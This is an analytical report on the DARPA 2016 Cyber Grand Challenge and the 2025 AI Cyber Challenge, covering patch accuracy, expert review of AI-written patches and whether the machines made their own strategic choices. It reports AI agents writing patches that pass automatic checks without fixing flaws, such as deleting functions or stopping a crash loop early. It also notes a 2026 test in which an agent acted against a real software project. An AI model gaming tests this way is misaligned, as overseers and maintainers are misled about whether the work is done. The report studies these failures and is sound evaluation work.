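The cause of Rubeus's drop is less certain. Its team, Deep Red, told Shellphish that it had also seen one program affect the readings of others. According to Lunge Technology, Rubeus replaced seven programs in round 29 and changed the filters for five of them. The downtime from these changes explains nearly all of that round's loss. The lower scores in rounds 27 and 28 could have come from earlier mass replacements, a patch or filter that slowed the whole server, or both.

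Lunge Technology lists two rounds in which Rubeus replaced the program CROMU_00094. In one of them, round 24, it also replaced two other programs. Rubeus changed CROMU_00094's filters both times. Because it often changed patches and filters together, it isn't possible to tell from the records which of them did the damage.

The drop probably kept Deep Red from winning a prize. If Rubeus had matched an idle machine from round 26 to round 30, it would have gained 6,933 points and overtaken Mechanical Phish for third place. If both machines had avoided their drops, Mechanical Phish would have stayed ahead by 652 points.

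Team Shellphish also complain of bad luck in the official availability readings. They compared each machine's average availability in the first round of every challenge, before anyone could have patched it. The averages ranged from 0.9985 for Jima to 0.9824 for Mechanical Phish. They calculate that if the luckiest and unluckiest teams had swapped readings, the gap between their scores would have shifted by 3.2%, more than the difference between second and third place.

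But luck may have affected the readings less than Shellphish believed. In round 0, all seven machines earned exactly 2,000 points for the same ten programs. Mechanical Phish and Rubeus, the machines with the sharp drops, had the two lowest averages. A slow server would also have affected new programs as well as old ones.

The numbers are consistent with this. Mechanical Phish's average amounts to a total shortfall of 1.44 over 82 challenges. Two new programs arrived in rounds 40 and 41, when the programs it was already running earned only about 40% of their normal points. If the new programs were slowed as much, they alone account for 1.2 of the shortfall. But Shellphish mention the slowdown only for programs that were already patched, so the explanation depends on whether it also affected the new ones.

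## How often were the AI-written patches of 2025 wrong?

In a laboratory test with a 2025 language model, human reviewers judged 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of another's to be wrong, although all had passed the automatic checks. In the final, the share of patches counted as accurate ranged from 23% to 100% among the seven systems, but this is not a comparable measure, since a patch could count as inaccurate merely because the same system had already fixed the flaw.

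The 2025 systems had the source code, so they could write the targeted fixes that the organisers had wanted in 2016. The rules no longer penalised slowdowns or downtime. The main danger was now semantically incorrect patches, which pass every automatic check but are still wrong.

### How the systems repaired a flaw

Zhang and colleagues found that all seven systems used much the same loop:

1. **Find the cause.** The system starts with an input that makes the program fail and a crash report, which lists the function calls in progress at that moment. In the greeter program, the report would point to the line that copies the name into memory. A language model would have to notice that nothing checks the length first.
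2. **Write a change.** The model searches the code for whatever else it needs and writes new lines to replace the faulty ones.
3. **Build the project.** A change that doesn't compile goes back to the model with the error message.
4. **Rerun the failing input.** If the program still crashes, the model tries again.
5. **Run the project's own tests.** These show whether ordinary functions still work, as far as the tests cover them. BugBuster skipped this step.
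6. **Submit.** Most systems first tried the patch on more failing inputs, and some checked whether an earlier patch already covered the same flaw.

Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell treated diagnosing the bug as a separate task, so that a model could settle on the cause before writing any code. According to DARPA, the systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

*PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of Atlantis that ran this loop with several agents. It calls a patch "plausible" if it passes steps 3 to 5, and explains that no automatic method can reliably tell whether a plausible patch to a large program is also correct. Atlantis submitted the first plausible patch that any agent produced. During development, the team noticed that some agents worked quickly but often removed a function or made it return early. In a project with few tests,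 such a patch would pass. If all the agents had started together, the fastest and least careful would usually have produced the first plausible patch, so the team put the more trustworthy agents first in the queue.

### What the accuracy figures count

The table gives each system's patch accuracy in the final, from Zhang and colleagues. The number of accurate patches follows from their percentages.

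| System | Counted patches | Accurate patches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artiphishell | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Atlantis | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Buttercup | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
| BugBuster | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |
| All seven | 202 | 99 | 49.0% |

Overall, about half of the counted patches were inaccurate, but some of these may have been good repairs. Under the scoring guide from AIxCC (2025), a patch was accurate only if the organisers selected it for scoring, so surplus patches counted as inaccurate along with useless ones. A system that sent four good patches for one flaw would therefore have had an accuracy of 25%. A system could also replace a patch with a better one, but the earlier version then counted against the system.

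Surplus patches probably explain much of the low accuracy of RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain. Zhang and colleagues found that the two systems' inaccurate patches came mainly in bursts on one or two challenges, and suspect that agents working in parallel produced them without checking enough for duplicates. The published totals don't separate surplus patches from useless ones.

The figure also leaves out patches that failed the project's functional tests, because the rules exempted them. Atlantis's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), identifies patches for two PDFBox flaws that passed the system's own checks but failed hidden functional tests. Under the guide, such patches would not have lowered a system's accuracy, no matter how many it submitted.

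Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that 16–21% of the patches from the more accurate systems were semantically incorrect. These percentages are 100% minus the accuracy of Atlantis and Buttercup. They include any surplus patches and failed builds but exclude patches that failed functional tests, so they are at best a rough estimate.

Kim, Min and colleagues give Atlantis a success rate of 72%, but this is a different measure, the share of the flaws it found that it also patched (31 of 43). They call this the second-highest rate in the final. The highest must have been Lacrosse's, since it patched the only flaw it found.

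### Why DARPA's patch rate changed

DARPA's headline patch rate is the share of planted flaws that at least one system repaired. In August 2025 the organisers announced that the systems had found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61% (CyberScoop, *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*). Those percentages were based on 70 planted flaws, but DARPA later corrected the total to 63, the number Zhang and colleagues use. The systems had still found 54 flaws and patched 43, so the rates rose to 86% and 68%.

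The corrected announcement still contains a mistake. Its main text says the systems patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but they patched 43 of 54, or about 80%. The 68% figure is the share of all 63 flaws, including those they didn't identify.

The same mistake affects the comparison with the semifinal. DARPA gives a semifinal patch rate of 25%, which is 15 of the 59 planted flaws, but the systems found only 22 flaws and patched 68% of those. In the final they patched about 80% of the flaws they found, and most of the rise in DARPA's patch rate came from finding more flaws. The comparison is approximate because a system in the final could also earn points for patching a flaw that nobody had proved.

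The headline rate counts a flaw as patched if at least one of the seven systems succeeded, however many wrong patches the others submitted, so it doesn't show how reliable any one system was.

The systems also patched 12 of the 25 real flaws that Zhang and colleagues counted. Kim, Min and colleagues report that Atlantis's patch for one of these, in PDFBox, was identical to the one the project's maintainer adopted.

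### What happened when people checked the patches

The best evidence on the quality of 2025 patches comes from a laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues, who ran two agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, on all 63 planted flaws. Claude Code is a general coding agent from Anthropic. MultiRetrieval, one of the eight patching agents in Atlantis, is a simple agent that searches the code and writes a patch.

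Both agents used the 19 February 2025 version of the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its training data ended in October 2024, before the organisers created the challenges, so it could not have memorised the answers. For each flaw, the researchers supplied an input that triggered it and the crash report. Each agent had three runs per flaw and could write up to three patches in each run. Two experts then examined the patches that passed the automatic checks.

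| Agent | Passed every automatic check | Semantically incorrect | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (37.7%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (45.6%) | 31 |

On the automatic checks alone, MultiRetrieval ranked above Claude Code. Human review reversed that order and cut the share of flaws counted as fixed from 84–90% to about half. The review took one person about a week per agent, while the models cost $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval.

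The counts combine the three runs, so a single run would probably have repaired fewer flaws.

Together, the two agents correctly repaired 36 flaws. The seven competition systems missed nine of these but repaired 16 others, for a total of 43, which matches DARPA's count. The nine misses were probably due more to breakdowns, missing proofs and time limits than to the quality of their patching agents, since most of the systems had agents at least comparable to these two.

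### How a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

The most obvious mistake was treating the symptom. Some planted flaws made a program loop forever on a certain file. Agents often added a limit that stopped the loop after a fixed number of passes. The file no longer hung the program, but the underlying fault remained. Such a limit can also stop the program from fully processing a valid file that needs more passes.

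Other patches removed the flaw but changed the program's normal behaviour. One patch for the image library libavif produced wrong colours at edges. When libavif converts an image from one colour format to another, the result for each pixel depends partly on its neighbours, and the patch handled those neighbours incorrectly. The project's tests didn't cover this.

A patch for Commons Compress, a Java library for archive files, had a similar fault. A malicious archive can contain a link that leads outside the folder where the user is unpacking it. A correct patch only has to check for such links, but this one rewrote relative links as absolute ones. A relative link still works after the user moves the whole folder, because its path starts from the link's own location, while an absolute link still points to the old location.

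An agent could also replace one bug with another. In the systemd flaw described earlier, the program kept a pointer to memory it had already released. One patch deleted the call that released the memory, which made the pointer safe to use but caused a memory leak, because the program then never released that memory.

Some patches fixed only part of the problem. The web server library Mongoose combines many source files into one large file. The crash reports named the small files, so the agents patched those and missed the large one. In Wireshark, agents relied on the length stated in a network packet, which an attacker can set to any number. To avoid that mistake, they needed to know which of the project's functions return a verified length.

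At least one of the competition systems repaired the systemd flaw correctly, so these cases were not beyond the technology of 2025. Three systems went further than required in shadowsocks, patching some of its five similar flaws without ever having triggered them. Some of these systems had detected the pattern and fixed all five places together.

### Did the safeguards help?

The teams used three main safeguards against wrong patches. The most common was to test a patch on several failing inputs, which would expose the greeter patch that blocks only 200-byte names. Teams also fuzzed the patched program for a while to look for new crashes. Some systems also used a language model to judge whether the patch dealt with the cause.

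The table compares these safeguards with patch accuracy. The last column shows which systems tried to avoid sending duplicates by looking for the smallest set of patches that would stop all their known failing inputs.

| System | Accuracy | Failing inputs tried before submission | Fuzzing after the patch | Review by a model | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artiphishell | 100% | Up to 20 per flaw | 5 minutes | Yes | Yes |
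| Atlantis | 84% | All | No | Yes | Yes |
| Buttercup | 79% | Up to 15 per sanitizer | No | No | Yes |
| BugBuster | 75% | All | No | No | Yes |
| Lacrosse | 33% | One | No | No | No |
| RoboDuck | 32% | All | No | No | No |
| FuzzingBrain | 23% | Up to 5 | 25 seconds, for unproven flaws | For unproven flaws | No |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the more accurate systems used several failing inputs, fuzzing after the patch, or feedback from a model. Some of the least accurate systems used these safeguards too. RoboDuck tried every failing input it had, and FuzzingBrain used all three safeguards to some extent.

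Only the last column cleanly separates the systems with high accuracy from those with low accuracy. All four systems that looked for the smallest set of patches reached at least 75%, and none of the other three got above 33%. This supports the view that the accuracy figures mostly reflect duplicates. However, those three were also the only systems that risked submitting patches for flaws they hadn't proved, and we can't separate the two effects with this data.

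Artiphishell's perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that was right 80% of the time would get 11 patches in a row right about 9% of the time. Artiphishell held its patches for at least an hour, then submitted them in order of how many failing inputs each one stopped. It found 28 flaws and patched only 11, so its filters may have discarded good patches as well as bad ones.

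*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested some of these checks more directly by giving 11 combinations of agent and model the same 213 repair tasks in C and C++. With the best combination, 97% of the patches stopped the original failing input, but only 82% also stopped other inputs that triggered the same flaw. The extra inputs therefore caught about one in six of the patches that had passed the test with the original input.

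Ten minutes of fuzzing that started from the original failing input and stayed close to its path through the program produced a median of 33 new failing inputs per flaw, compared with four from ten minutes of ordinary fuzzing.

Testing with more failing inputs can't expose a patch like the one that rewrote links, because the patched program never crashes. Shen and colleagues therefore ran harmless inputs through the patched program and compared its output with that of a version they had repaired by hand. Without this comparison, the agents appeared to solve 8 percentage points more of the tasks on average. The researchers inspected all 18 of one agent's patches that failed only this check, and all were wrong.

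None of the competition teams used this kind of check. Maintainers would also find it hard to use, because a program that needs a patch has no correct version to compare with. They could compare the patched program with the original, but some of the differences would be intended.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) supports using a model to review patches. The team took patches for the same flaw from several agents, kept those that had passed the automatic checks, and asked a model to choose the best. The chosen patches were at least as good overall as those of the best single agent, and three candidates were usually enough. Team Atlanta suggests that a wrong patch is easier to recognise beside a right one, because it often adds needless checks or takes a roundabout route. Atlantis could not make this comparison in the final because it stopped at the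 first valid patch.

### Do newer models write better patches?

Newer models write better patches, but many wrong ones still pass automatic checks. In February 2026, Team Atlanta repeated the laboratory test on the same 63 flaws with ten combinations of coding agent and newer model, and reviewed all 630 results by hand.

| | Flaws correctly repaired | Passing patches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
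| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 33 of 63 | 38% |
| Best combinations, 2026 | About 45 of 63 | About 20% |
| Weakest combination, 2026 | About 36 of 63 | About 40% |

The best error rate had roughly halved in a year, but the weakest combination of model and agent software was about as unreliable as the 2025 agent. The model mattered more than the software, and the clearest improvement came from replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6.

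The comparison may understate the progress, because each 2026 combination had one run while the 2025 agent had three. It could also overstate the progress, because the 2025 model was trained before the challenges existed, and Team Atlanta does not say the same of the newer models. What a model remembers from training can affect tests like these. When Shen and colleagues tested three agents on 300 publicly known flaws, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the project developers' own.

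Team Atlanta sorted 145 wrong patches into familiar kinds of mistake, with some patches in more than one group. Of these, 55 changed the program's normal behaviour, 38 treated the symptom rather than the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak. Many agents' patches for Wireshark still trusted the packet lengths. The reviewers disagreed about only four patches, so the error rates don't depend much on borderline judgements.

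*PatchBench* is a harder test because Shen and colleagues chose flaws that must be fixed outside the functions named in the crash report. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that memorised answers wouldn't work. They also tested the three prize-winning systems from the 2025 final with newer models.

| Agent | Model | Stopped the original failing input | Passed all checks |
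|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | Both of the above | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 29.6% |

The two OpenHands rows show the effect of using a newer model in the same software. The share of tasks solved rose from 42% to 58%, but the share of patches that stopped the original input from causing a crash barely changed. Checking only whether the crash was gone would therefore have missed nearly all of the improvement. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task improved the best agent's result only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

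All three competition systems did worse than general coding agents using the same models. Shen and colleagues attribute part of Atlantis's shortfall to agents designed for the weaker models of early 2025. One agent could change only a single function per patch, a limit that compensated for the older models' poor planning but now gets in the way. Buttercup often failed to retrieve the code it needed. In one task, it stopped a crash in the network library nDPI by deleting the whole section that extracts information about encrypted connections.

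AI-written patches fail more often when the cause of a flaw lies far from the crash. *Prism* (2026) evaluates one of the agents from Atlantis on 92 competition flaws, and the agent fixed 77. It fixed 13 of the 21 that needed a repair at a location not in the crash report (62%) and 64 of the other 71 (90%). In *PatchBench*, half of the best agent's wrong patches added a check near the crash that blocked the original input but left other ways to trigger the flaw.

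Even the stricter checks in *PatchBench* missed some errors. Shen and colleagues reviewed patches that had passed every check and found that about 7% of those from Atlantis and from Codex fixed only part of the bug's cause.

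## Did any machine make a strategic choice its designers had not written?

Nobody has shown that a machine in the 2016 final made a strategic choice outside the rules and options its team had given it. People had written the most cunning tricks of that final, including decoy attacks and booby-trapped patches. In 2025, language-model agents took steps no one had written, but these were about how to repair code. The teams had settled the competitive questions, such as when to submit a patch and how much to guess, before the final began.

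### Four ways an action can come about

A choice is strategic here if it takes into account the scoring rules or the opponents. The table sorts actions by how much of each one the designers wrote, with examples from an imaginary contest over the greeter program.

| Class | What the designers wrote | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The condition and the action | The machine patches the greeter in its second round |
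| Listed choice | The possible actions and a way to compare them | The machine estimates the score for patching and for waiting, and takes the higher |
| Interaction | How each part behaves, but not the joint result | One machine patches after every crash, another sends a crash after every patch, and the two go on all day |
| Unlisted step | A goal and some tools, but not the action | An agent with orders to fix the greeting also fixes the same mistake in the farewell |

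A choice is scripted whether the system follows a fixed rule or picks from a list of options, because its designers wrote the decision rule in both cases. This test applies to kinds of action, not individual details. A fuzzer produces inputs nobody has written down, but the only kind of action it can take is trying another input, which its designers specified.

### The tricks that people wrote in 2016

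Mayhem sent traffic every round, even when it had no exploit, to make it harder for rivals to pick out the real attacks. If it could crash a program but couldn't turn the crash into an exploit, it sent the crashing input anyway. Alex Rebert, the team's leader, explains in Vamosi's interviews that some rivals would probably patch whenever one of their programs crashed. Each needless patch would cause a round of downtime.

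These were fixed rules that carried little risk, because failed attacks weren't penalized. It isn't clear that they worked. They can't have influenced Mechanical Phish, which patched almost everything regardless. They might have fooled the unnamed machine that Price and colleagues describe, which generally patched after signs of a break-in.

Mayhem's team had supplied both the option to patch and the reasoning for choosing it, although its patching looks more like judgement. If Mayhem found a flaw within moments of receiving a program (Rebert's example is two seconds), it became more likely to patch, on the assumption that rivals would soon find the flaw too. It combined the time taken with other signs, such as crashes, and weighed the danger against the drawbacks of patching.

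Mechanical Phish followed a simpler policy of attacking as early and as often as possible, which its designers, Team Shellphish, call "Total War". They had considered holding exploits back so that victims couldn't copy them, but decided against it because the machine couldn't reliably tell whether a rival already had an exploit for the same program.

They put more ingenuity into the patches. Besides the instruction that froze QEMU, they added code that rewrote itself as it ran and code that multiplied the paths a symbolic execution tool would have to follow. They also added two lures. One sent secret bytes to an output channel that attackers never receive, so that a careless rival might mistake this for a leak and build a useless exploit from it. The other looked like a back door that gave an attacker control of the program, but it scrambled the attacker's values with a random number before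 using them.

Every patched program also contained a real back door, in case a rival submitted Mechanical Phish's patch as its own. When the program received a four-byte signal, it sent back one of 524,288 numerical puzzles, and Mechanical Phish could look up the answer in a list prepared beforehand. A rival without the list would have needed about 4.3 billion guesses on average to find the answer, within the game's ten-second limit. Team Shellphish don't mention any rival copying a patch, so Mechanical Phish may never have used the back door.

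Fear of such traps had a larger effect than the traps themselves. Mechanical Phish's designers didn't dare run their heavier analysis on rivals' patched programs, and they knew of no other team that did. This caution defeated much of the purpose of letting opponents download patched programs. The deterrence acted on the human designers, who had guessed before the final what other teams might hide. During the game, Mechanical Phish followed a fixed rule that reserved the heavier analysis for the original programs.

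In the 2015 qualifier, at least one team that qualified had found a loophole in the scoring and written a rule for its machine to exploit it. Team Shellphish studied the published patches and found that the team's patches replaced every crashing instruction with a command to end the program. A program that greets users by name, for example, would quit when it received an overlong name. The qualifier tested only for crashes, and an orderly exit didn't count as one, so the team earned defence points. Anyone who saw only the patches might think the machine had discovered the loophole itself.

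### The exploit and the filter

The best candidate for unscripted strategy in 2016 is an exchange between two machines. Wiens (2017), in *DARPA CGC Recap*, a message to a security mailing list, describes it as a favourite moment from an analysis of the final. It had four steps:

1. The attacker exploited a program through an overflow like the greeter's. Its exploit ran code that the attacker had placed in the program's memory, and it disguised the address of the secret page it was reading.
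2. The defender submitted a patch as fast as the rules allowed. Among other changes, the patch stopped the program from running code in that part of memory.
3. The attacker sent a new exploit built from fragments of the program's own code, which the patch didn't block. This version left the address of the secret page visible in the network traffic.
4. The defender installed a network filter that blocked data containing the start of that address, and the exploit stopped working.

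Wiens estimates that the whole exchange took less time than very good human hackers would have needed to write the first exploit.

Each step was probably standard. The patch came from a set of protections that the defending team applied to some of its programs. The defender must have been Rubeus or Xandra, the only machines with filters, and those filters usually blocked references to the secret page. Wiens doesn't name the attacker, but at least one finalist team had planned for this situation. Mechanical Phish's exploit tool could either run its own code or reuse fragments of the program's code, and its designers included the second method because rivals might block the first.

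It is harder to say whether the machines were responding to each other. An attacker that tried its methods from quickest to slowest would have sent the second exploit at about the same time even if the defender had never patched. The filter might likewise have been a routine second measure for any program that kept losing points. The filter would have been useless against the first exploit, which hid the address, and it worked on the second only because the new method happened to expose the address.

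Wiens doesn't claim to know. The analysts could see only what the machines submitted, and some teams couldn't explain their own machines' behaviour because they had kept too few logs or couldn't tell which component had started an action. On this evidence, the machines in the exchange were choosing from options their designers had listed. To show that the attacker did more than that, someone would have to rerun it against a defender that never patched and see whether the second exploit still appeared.

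### Could a machine have calculated a better strategy?

Shortly after the final, members of the Mayhem and Mechanical Phish teams worked together on a way for machines to calculate strategy. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models a contest between two players over a single vulnerability. In each round, a player who knows about the vulnerability can attack with it, patch it or keep it for later, while a player who doesn't can only wait.

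The difficulty is that every action may give the flaw away. An opponent who detects an attack can copy it, and an opponent who studies a patch can work out what it fixes. Neither player knows whether the other has already found the flaw, so each keeps an estimate. Let b be the chance that the opponent already knows, p the chance of finding the flaw independently in one round, and q the chance of detecting and copying an attack. After a quiet round the estimate rises to

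1 − (1 − b)(1 − p),

and after a round with an attack the overall chance is

1 − (1 − b)(1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose the opponent starts with no knowledge, p is 10% and q is 50%. The chance that the opponent knows is 10% after one round without an attack and 55% after one round with an attack. Waiting is also risky, because the chance reaches 41% after five rounds even if the player never attacks.

The program then works backwards from the last round to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing only their own. In tests, the calculation took seconds for games of up to 50 rounds.

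Bao and colleagues found cases in which both players do best to patch and never attack, whereas under earlier models at least one player should always attack. In one case, the weaker player has ten times as much to lose as to gain, the stronger player detects 90% of attacks, and both can patch quickly. Both would attack if copying were impossible, and the weaker player would attack if the stronger one took twice as long to patch. In another case, the best plan is to reveal the flaw, patch quickly and attack two rounds later, while the opponent is still patching. Aggression made more sense in short games, because players had less reason to worry about retaliation.

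Researchers tested the model by replaying the 2016 final with a more strategic version of Mechanical Phish. They treated each program as a separate game and combined the other six machines into one opponent. In one test, they estimated the machines' abilities from the first 80 rounds and applied the strategy to the 11 programs in play after that. Mechanical Phish's total score on those programs rose from 38,599 to 40,733. Its score improved on five of them and fell on none.

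In the other test, the estimates were based on only the first 15 rounds. At first the modified machine planned as if patches had no side effects. Once it had data on how much a patch reduced availability, it compared that loss with the expected damage from attacks and adjusted its plans. It finished with 268,543 points, about 14,000 more than the real machine and enough for second place.

Most of that large improvement came from patching less. Team Shellphish estimated that never patching would have scored only 1,478 points fewer, and that the simple rule of patching after attacking would have scored more. The simulations rest on different assumptions, so the ranking of the three strategies isn't reliable, but they give little evidence that elaborate calculation helped in the final.

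The replay also left out some of the real game's difficulties. The other machines couldn't change their behaviour in response. The model assumes that nobody bluffs, so it doesn't account for Mayhem's decoys. It also treats programs as independent, but in the real final one bad patch apparently slowed everything on Mechanical Phish's server.

Even if a finalist had used this method, it would have chosen from options its designers had listed. A machine that calculates the best moment to attack may surprise its designers with the timing, but it can only attack, patch, keep the flaw for later use, or wait.

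### How much should a system guess?

The 2025 systems couldn't see one another, so their main strategic problem was how much to risk on uncertain answers. A system could submit a patch for a flaw it suspected but had never triggered, though this might lower its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that three systems did this, each following a timing rule its designers had written.

| System | Patches without its own proof | Points lost for inaccuracy | Place |
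|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | No | 0.4 | 1 |
| Buttercup | No | 0.6 | 2 |
| RoboDuck | After at least 45 minutes, depending on the success of earlier patches | 16.3 | 3 |
| FuzzingBrain | From halfway through the time allowed | 13.5 | 4 |
| Artiphishell | No | 0.1 | 5 |
| BugBuster | No | 0.3 | 6 |
| Lacrosse | 30 minutes before the deadline | 1.1 | 7 |

Atlantis could have done the same, but Trail of Bits reports that Atlantis's team switched the feature off before the final to protect its accuracy. Trail of Bits based this comparison on interviews with its rivals and called it a best guess. It also reports that Theori, the team behind RoboDuck, had worked out a mathematical rule that allowed up to two speculative patches for every patch backed by a proof.

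The scoring formula may explain why a limit of two was attractive. Suppose a system proves and patches one flaw halfway through a challenge and bundles the two, for 9 points in all. It then adds two speculative patches. If both are wrong, half of its submissions are inaccurate and its total falls to 8.44. If one is right, that patch earns another 4.5 points and the total rises to about 13.45. Adding the two patches therefore raises the expected score if the chance that one is right is better than about one in nine.

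RoboDuck finished 8.7 points behind Buttercup and would have come second without its 16.3-point penalty. Zhang and colleagues point to bursts of invalid submissions, probably from agents working in parallel, rather than the speculative patches as the cause. RoboDuck's proofs were also unusually inaccurate, at 62%, which a rule about patches can't explain.

Guessing may even have gained RoboDuck more points than it lost. RoboDuck had 20 accurate patches, and at least four of them never appeared in a correct bundle with a proof. If those four were speculative, they earned roughly 20 points at RoboDuck's average score per patch, more than the whole penalty. But they may have been ordinary patches that the system failed to link to proofs before it stopped gaining points, and the published figures don't show which they were.

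The guessing rule was therefore fixed, and the bursts probably came from interactions between agents that each did roughly what their designers intended.

The cautious teams also had strategies. Buttercup tested its proofs against existing patches, presumably its own, and looked for inputs that might defeat rivals' patches too. daniel.haxx.se also describes competitors trying to "poke holes" in one another's patches. No system could see a rival's patch, so Buttercup could only submit promising inputs without knowing whether they would work. It risked very little by doing so because duplicate proofs didn't count against accuracy.

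The systems also differed in how they handled the 13 bug reports that the organisers sent for assessment. Buttercup called a report correct only if it had a matching proof and otherwise gave no answer, so it answered one report and got it right. BugBuster used a language model to judge each report, answered all 13 and got ten right. RoboDuck at first marked a report as incorrect if it matched nothing on its list of suspected flaws, then changed its answer if new evidence turned up. Its designers had written both the first answer and the condition for revising it.

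### What did the language-model agents decide?

Within these rules, the agents were free to choose which files to read and what to search for, and they wrote the patches. Buttercup, which otherwise kept its models to fixed workflows, let an agent decide what kind of flaw to target when it wrote a proof of vulnerability. Other decisions were narrower. A model that judges whether a bug report is correct is choosing from options its designers listed, even if nobody can say exactly how it reached the answer.

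The clearest example of a step the designers had not written came in shadowsocks, where three systems repaired copies of a repeated flaw without ever triggering those copies. Two of the three were designed to create a patch only when they had a proof of a flaw to start from. An agent fixing one copy evidently fixed the others too.

The agents could plausibly have recognised the pattern, since programmers often correct every copy of a mistake once they have found one, and language models learn from programmers' work. An agent might also have rewritten a larger part of the code to tidy it and removed the other flaws by accident. There's no sign that an agent removed the extra flaws to earn more points. The designers could also have foreseen this kind of step, even if not this particular case. BugBuster's team had built its system to produce "super patches" that fixed several flaws at once.

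Agents also took steps that their designers had neither listed nor wanted. During the development of Atlantis, for example, they wrote patches that removed a function or made it return early. A person had to think of the similar shortcut used in the 2015 qualifier and write it down, but ten years later the agents arrived at theirs without instructions.

These shortcuts are closer to strategy than the shadowsocks repairs, because they pass the tests without serving their purpose. But an agent that wrongly believed the function was unnecessary would have produced the same patch. Telling a deliberate shortcut from a mistake would require knowing what the agent had worked out about the tests, which the patch alone doesn't show.

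AI tools wrote over 90% of FuzzingBrain's code, so some of its rules may not have been written by a person. But its rule to wait until halfway before guessing was as fixed during the final as any other team's, and its designers could have read it beforehand.

### Flaws that nobody had planted

Machines in both competitions found flaws that the organisers didn't know about. In *DARPA CGC Recap*, a message in the same mailing-list discussion, Auto (2017) quotes an early count by Chris Eagle, one of the 2016 organisers, who found unintended flaws in at least five of the exploited challenges. Thompson and Vidas later reported six.

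The machines made such discoveries by following fixed rules, not by taking initiative. A fuzzer reports any input that makes a program fail, and the machines had no information about which flaws the organisers had planted. They also found mostly the kinds of flaws their tools were good at finding. Eagle notes that most of the flaws were overflows like the greeter's, and he saw only one genuine success with a harder type, which corrupts memory that a program requests while running.

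In 2025 the organisers hoped the systems would find flaws they had not planted. AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the March version of the rules, has a section on such flaws. Seven of the 24 projects contained no planted flaws. Each of the seven competing systems found at least one unplanted flaw.

In August 2025, DARPA counted 18 real flaws, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. CyberScoop reported that all 11 patches were for Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Neither DARPA nor the study explains why the totals differ.

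DARPA removed seven flaws when it corrected its count of planted flaws, and the number of real flaws later rose by seven. The organisers do not seem to have simply moved seven flaws from one list to the other, because the number of planted flaws that the systems had found stayed at 54. If seven of those had turned out to be real, it should have fallen to 47.

More likely, the organisers were still sorting crashes when they announced the winners. They had to decide which crashes came from the same flaw, and they had no prepared answers to check against for unplanted flaws. Zhang and colleagues mention that the organisers kept updating the data during the study. Late sorting would also fit the patch count, which rose by only one. The distinction between planted and unplanted flaws is blurred anyway, because a few of the 63 "planted" vulnerabilities were real flaws that the organisers came across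 while preparing the challenges.

### Does everything trace back to the designers?

There is a good case that the machines' strategic choices trace back to their designers. A person thought of every 2016 trick whose origin is known. The 2025 teams decided how far their systems should guess, gave the agents room to act, and chose the checks that a patch had to pass. When an agent deleted a function to stop a crash, it used freedom that its designers had granted, and stricter tests might have caught the deletion.

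This is a convincing account of responsibility, but it has little bearing on what the designers foresaw. Everything a program does, including its bugs, traces back to its makers in some sense. Mechanical Phish's designers wrote the rule that withdrew slow patches, but they didn't expect it to withdraw nearly all of them when one program slowed the server.

Combined parts can behave in ways no designer foresaw, which is the argument for the opposing view. The mass withdrawal of patches and RoboDuck's bursts of invalid submissions support it, and the exchange between exploit and filter may too. But most of these surprises hurt the machine that produced them. They show that designers can fail to predict how their own rules will work together, not that a machine had a plan. The exchange looks most like a plan, but it also has the poorest records, and a machine following ordinary rules can seem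 mysterious when nobody logs which rule it followed.

People devised the known strategy, but many of the results surprised them. Designers left more decisions to the machine in the 2025 competition than in the 2016 one, when a team had to list every method of repair. By 2025 a team could describe the goal and let an agent choose the method, so agents routinely took steps that no one had listed.

The machines had little opportunity in either final to make a strategic choice their designers had not written. Those in the 2016 final had no component that could propose a new kind of action, although they could observe their opponents and the scores. The 2025 agents could propose new kinds of action but could not observe an opponent.

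## How far do these results apply to AI agents attacking live networks?

The two finals are good evidence of how long-running autonomous software breaks down, but weaker evidence of what an AI agent would do on a network that other people use, because the systems in the finals could not reach anyone outside the competition. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave newer agents open internet access during a hacking exercise, and one of them acted against a real software project.

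### What did the competitions leave out?

| | 2016 final | 2025 final | AISI's test, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who launched attacks | The organisers, using the machines' exploits | Nobody | The agents |
| Bystanders within reach | None | None | Anyone on the internet |
| Internet access | None | Limited to what the systems needed | Open |
| Movement from machine to machine | Impossible | Impossible | Possible in a simulated network |
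| Changes in the target | Opponents patched their programs | None | Real people could reply and object |

An intruder on a live network usually has more to do after breaking into one computer, such as finding passwords for the next one. In the 2016 final, an attack ended with the break-in, which the referee recorded as a success once the exploit had set two registers or extracted four secret bytes. The attacker couldn't leave anything behind for later, because the competition's operating system, DECREE, had no files.

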